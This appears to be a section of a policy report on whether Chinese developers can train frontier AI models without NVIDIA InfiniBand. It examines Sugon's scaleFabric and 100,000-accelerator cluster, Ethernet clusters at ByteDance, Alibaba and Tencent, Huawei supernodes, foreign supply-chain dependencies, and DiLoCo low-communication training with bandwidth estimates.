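BIS put the supercomputer maker Sugon on the Entity List in 2019. Sugon therefore can't count on buying InfiniBand equipment from NVIDIA, even equipment that a Chinese company not on the list could import without a licence.

In March 2026, Sugon launched scaleFabric, a 400 Gb/s RDMA network designed to match NVIDIA's Quantum-2 generation. The company says it developed the switch chip, adapter, underlying circuit designs and management software itself, according to a Global Times report by Ma Jun. *ScaleFabric* (Lockwood, 2026) describes it as an implementation of 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, while Chinese reports call it "InfiniBand-like". It is unclear whether scaleFabric works with NVIDIA's equipment, but a buyer with an all-Sugon cluster wouldn't need it to.

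Each scaleFabric switch has 80 ports, compared with 64 on NVIDIA's Quantum-2 switch. With the fat-tree formulas, 80-port switches can connect:

- 80²/2 = 3,200 accelerators with two levels
- 80³/4 = 128,000 accelerators with three levels

Three levels of 64-port switches stop at 65,536, so the extra ports let Sugon connect 100,000 accelerators without a fourth level.

Sugon also has its own scale-up system, the scaleX640, which puts 640 accelerators in one cabinet. Sugon claims that it trains and runs trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models 30–40% faster than conventional designs (李, 2025, *2025世界互联网大会:中科曙光发布全球首款单机柜640卡超节点scaleX640*). Sugon also completed a stability test of more than 30 days.

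Sixteen of these cabinets make up a 10,240-accelerator cluster connected by Sugon's 400 Gb/s scaleFabric network. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* reports a latency of under 1 microsecond and a cost saving of 30%. DeepSeek measured 2.8 microseconds between two machines on InfiniBand, but the comparison doesn't show that scaleFabric is faster, because Sugon's figure may cover only part of the route.

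The largest system is the Sugon 8000, which Sugon opened on 10 July 2026 as China's first all-domestic cluster of 100,000 accelerators. It uses scaleFabric to connect chips from Hygon, another Chinese company. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026) reports that Sugon had adapted more than 300 applications to the system and scaled more than 70 of them to 10,000 accelerators. Sugon has also started work on a second system of the same size.

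Dozens of applications have scaled to 10,000 accelerators, which suggests that the network works well at that size. But the main examples are simulations of protein folding, water molecules and turbulence. Many simulations exchange data mainly between neighbouring parts of the problem, whereas training regularly involves exchanges among all the copies of a model. None of the published results describes training a large language model, or a single job that used all 100,000 accelerators. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes the system as "capable of supporting" that many, which leaves some doubt about how many Sugon has installed.

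### Ethernet clusters at ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

China's big internet companies have the strongest record of training without InfiniBand. In 2024, ByteDance reported training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 NVIDIA GPUs over Ethernet at 55% of their peak speed. That is higher than the 40% in this report's worked examples, but ByteDance used the A100, an older chip that is easier to keep busy because it calculates more slowly.

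In the same year, Alibaba described an Ethernet network that can connect about 15,000 GPUs with only two levels of switches. Each GPU's adapter connects to two switches, so training can continue if one fails. Alibaba reported that models trained up to 14.9% faster than on its previous network. Tencent claimed that its Xingmai 2.0 network could speed up training by 20% compared with the earlier version and support more than 100,000 GPUs, though that number is a design limit, not the size of a training run.

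These clusters still relied on American technology. Their GPUs came from NVIDIA, and ByteDance's switches used Broadcom's Tomahawk 4 chips. Ordinary Chinese companies can usually buy such switches without a US licence, so a new rule covering only InfiniBand would have had little effect on ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent.

Chinese companies may come to depend less on American suppliers. Alibaba and Baidu both showed supernodes with Chinese chips in July 2026, and the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to have nearly 80% of China's AI server chip market this year, according to 李's report from the Shanghai AI conference.

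The evidence that these systems can train large models varies a great deal:

| System | Accelerators | Network | Public evidence of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance MegaScale | 12,288 NVIDIA GPUs | Ethernet | A 175-billion-parameter model |
| Huawei's Pangu cluster | About 6,000 Ascend chips | Huawei's | A 718-billion-parameter model |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 per supernode | UnifiedBus, with RoCE between supernodes | A test on 256 chips and Huawei's general claims |
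| Atlas 950 | 1,024 shown, 8,192 announced | UnifiedBus | No named model |
| Sugon 8000 | 100,000 | scaleFabric | Simulations, but no named language model |
| Ascend 960 supernode | 4,096 planned | Optical | None, because the chips are due in 2027 |

Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE is the best-documented example of a very large model trained on Chinese chips. In 2025, Huawei reported training the model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed. DeepSeek achieved 44% on its H800s by a similar measure, although different models and software could explain much of the gap. Huawei also says the CloudMatrix 384 is the only Chinese supernode to have trained a state-of-the-art model, but Li's report doesn't name the model or the number of supernodes.

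### Parts that still come from abroad

The accelerators themselves are the most serious weakness. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that TSMC in Taiwan had made the vast majority of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Huawei got around US restrictions by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. TSMC supplied 2.9 million processors, enough for 800,000 single-processor 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

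Lockwood attributes the 910C's processors to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Both accounts could be right if SMIC took over production as the TSMC stock ran out. SMIC itself relies on equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The 910C also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei stockpiled enough for 1.6 million chips, mainly from Samsung, before the United States restricted its export.

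A scale-out network needs fewer switch chips, so they are a smaller manufacturing problem. A full three-level network of 80-port switches connects 128,000 accelerators with 8,000 switches, or one for every 16 accelerators. UnifiedBus needs many more per accelerator, with 448 switch chips for 384 accelerators. If these switch chips require the same advanced production lines as the Ascend chips, Huawei has to divide that capacity between switch chips and accelerators.

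Neither Huawei nor Sugon appears to have said who manufactures its switch chips. NVIDIA's Quantum-2 and Broadcom's Tomahawk 4 both use 7-nanometre technology, which SMIC also has, so Chinese factories could probably make chips for 400 Gb/s switches. The fastest current switches need more advanced production, which China would find harder to match.

Fast networks also depend on a circuit called a SerDes, which turns data into a fast stream of signals and back. Designing a SerDes that works reliably over a long trace or cable is difficult, and many chip companies license one from US specialists such as Synopsys or Cadence. Sugon says its core circuit designs are its own. The claim matters because a company that licensed its SerDes from an American supplier could lose access to newer versions.

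China's position in optical modules is much stronger. Two Chinese makers, Innolight and Eoptolink, supply NVIDIA and big American cloud companies. But their modules often use signal-processing chips from Broadcom or Marvell, and some use foreign lasers. Huawei avoided the need for these chips in the CloudMatrix 384 by using linear modules, which have no signal processor. The switch or accelerator at each end has to clean up the signal instead, which requires an even better SerDes.

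A Chinese builder is therefore more likely to run short of accelerators than of network equipment. China also has some leverage through optical modules, since American data centres would have trouble replacing Chinese suppliers quickly.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Instead of using a different fast network, developers can have GPUs communicate less often. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets several groups of GPUs train separately for a while before they combine their results. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) calls these groups poorly connected "islands" of computing power.

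A round of DiLoCo works as follows:

1. Every island starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each island trains on its own share of the data for H steps, often several hundred, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, a standard method for turning gradients into parameter updates. Island i ends up with parameters θᵢ.
3. Each island calculates how far its parameters have moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The islands perform an all-reduce to find the average movement, Δ.
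5. Every island applies the same update to the original θ and begins the next round.

The last update works like an ordinary training step, but with Δ in place of a gradient. It also uses momentum, a running total of earlier movements that keeps the parameters heading in a consistent direction:

m ← μm + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μm)

Here m is the momentum, μ sets how much of the earlier movement to keep, and η sets the size of the update.

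The islands' parameters diverge during each round because each island trains on different data. A larger H reduces communication but lets the parameters diverge further, and averaging very different sets of parameters may produce a model worse than any of the originals. In ordinary data parallelism, the copies stay identical because they exchange gradients after every step.

### What 500 local steps save

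Suppose four data centres train the 70-billion-parameter model together. Each has 1,024 H100s and takes 4.1 seconds per step. The parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits each, so each data centre sends 1.5 × 140 = 210 GB in an all-reduce among the four.

With H = 500, the data centres exchange data once every 2,050 seconds, or about 34 minutes, instead of every 4.1 seconds. If the GPUs stop training during an exchange, the total time grows as follows:

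| Link from each data centre | Time per exchange | Training time, exchanging every step | Training time, exchanging every 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 Gb/s | 17 seconds | 5.1 times as long | 1% longer |
| 10 Gb/s | 168 seconds | 42 times as long | 8% longer |
| 1 Gb/s | 28 minutes | 411 times as long | 82% longer |

A 10 Gb/s link is therefore enough to connect 1,024-GPU data centres for this job, though it is far slower than a single GPU's InfiniBand connection. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues and compresses the data into fewer bits. Even without compression, the exchange would need only about 0.8 Gb/s if it were spread evenly over the whole round.

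These savings apply only between data centres. Inside each one, 1,024 GPUs still have to exchange gradients at every step, which requires InfiniBand or good Ethernet. A builder would have to make each island small enough to run on a scale-up network alone to do without a fast scale-out network entirely.

Whether that is possible depends on the size of the model. The estimate of 102 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B implies that training takes about 20 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 terabytes. Eight H100s have only 0.64 terabytes, but eight B300s have about 2.3, so a single B300 node could be an island. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs nearly 14 terabytes, which is too much for any eight-GPU node, but a CloudMatrix 384 has about 49. Supernodes and DiLoCo could therefore work well together, with UnifiedBus handling the heavy traffic within each supernode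 and ordinary links carrying the occasional exchange between them.

The difficulty is the number of islands. A 32,000-GPU run with eight GPUs per island would have 4,000 islands, compared with eight in the original DiLoCo paper's main experiments. With so many, each would train on only a tiny part of the data in a round, and their combined batch may be too large to train the model efficiently.

### Loss of quality and the largest runs

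*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on a language model. It measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Nodes | Exchange every step | Every 128 steps | Every 512 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 34.13 | 35.35 | 36.37 |
| 4 | 34.12 | 33.33 | 35.99 |

Exchanging every 512 steps made perplexity 5–7% worse. Exchanging every 128 steps made it 4% worse on two nodes but 2% better on four, so small differences may be due to chance or to the settings. On two nodes, using 512 local steps cut total traffic about 8,500-fold, from 200,000 GB to 23.6 GB. That is nearly 17 times the reduction that less frequent exchanges alone can explain. The ordinary run may have exchanged gradients several times per step, which would exaggerate DiLoCo's advantage.

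DiLoCo may reduce quality less in larger models. Google researchers reported in 2025 that its results improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, in experiments on models with up to 10 billion parameters. If that trend continues, the loss of quality would not be a serious obstacle to training frontier models across a few large islands. But frontier models are far larger than the ones they tested.

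Several groups have trained complete models over slow links. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, finished the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 in November 2024, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. In April 2026, Google reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected at 2–5 Gb/s. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from March 2026, is one of the largest examples. Volunteers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, using a method related to DiLoCo. Its developers report that it performs about as well as models trained in a single data centre with similar compute.

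At six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V3, estimated the same way, and less than 1/200 of a 10^26-operation run. INTELLECT-1, trained on 1 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10^22 operations, or less than 1/1,600 of a 10^26-operation run.

These projects were small partly because they had few GPUs, so their size doesn't show the limit of the method. A state or a large company with ten well-equipped data centres could attempt a far bigger run than a group of volunteers. It would probably also install faster links between its sites. A 100 Gb/s link is slow for a training cluster but easy to get between Chinese cities, and at that speed the exchanges in the four-site example would take almost no time.

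### How far Chinese models are behind

Epoch AI estimates, using its own index of many benchmarks, that the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. If export rules on networks were holding China back badly, one might expect its models to lag far behind.

The estimate compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. China's lag is probably similar, since many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But a closed Chinese model could be closer to the frontier than any open one, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

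The gap is also very weak evidence about networks, because Chinese developers often don't disclose what they train on. They may use NVIDIA GPUs with InfiniBand bought before the restrictions, Ethernet clusters, Huawei's systems or rented GPUs abroad. DeepSeek trained V3 on InfiniBand, so its success is not evidence that developers don't need it.

The effect of a poor network might not show in a model's release date or benchmark scores, because a company could make up for it with more GPUs. Suppose its GPUs spend 20% of their time waiting for data that a better network would have delivered sooner. With 25% more GPUs, the company could finish training on the same day if the extra GPUs were equally productive, though the model would cost more.

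Other differences could easily matter more than the network. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, which slows them down, but they can learn from published American research and from the outputs of American models. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training on their models' answers without permission. Better data or a more efficient model design can also make up for a lot of lost computing time.

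Training the same model on the same number of identical chips over two networks would be a direct test, and Meta came close to doing this with RoCE and InfiniBand. Sugon could run a similar comparison between scaleFabric and Ethernet, and Huawei could publish step times for one large model on 1, 10 and 100 supernodes. Those results would show how much a Chinese network slows training, which can't be determined from rankings of finished models.
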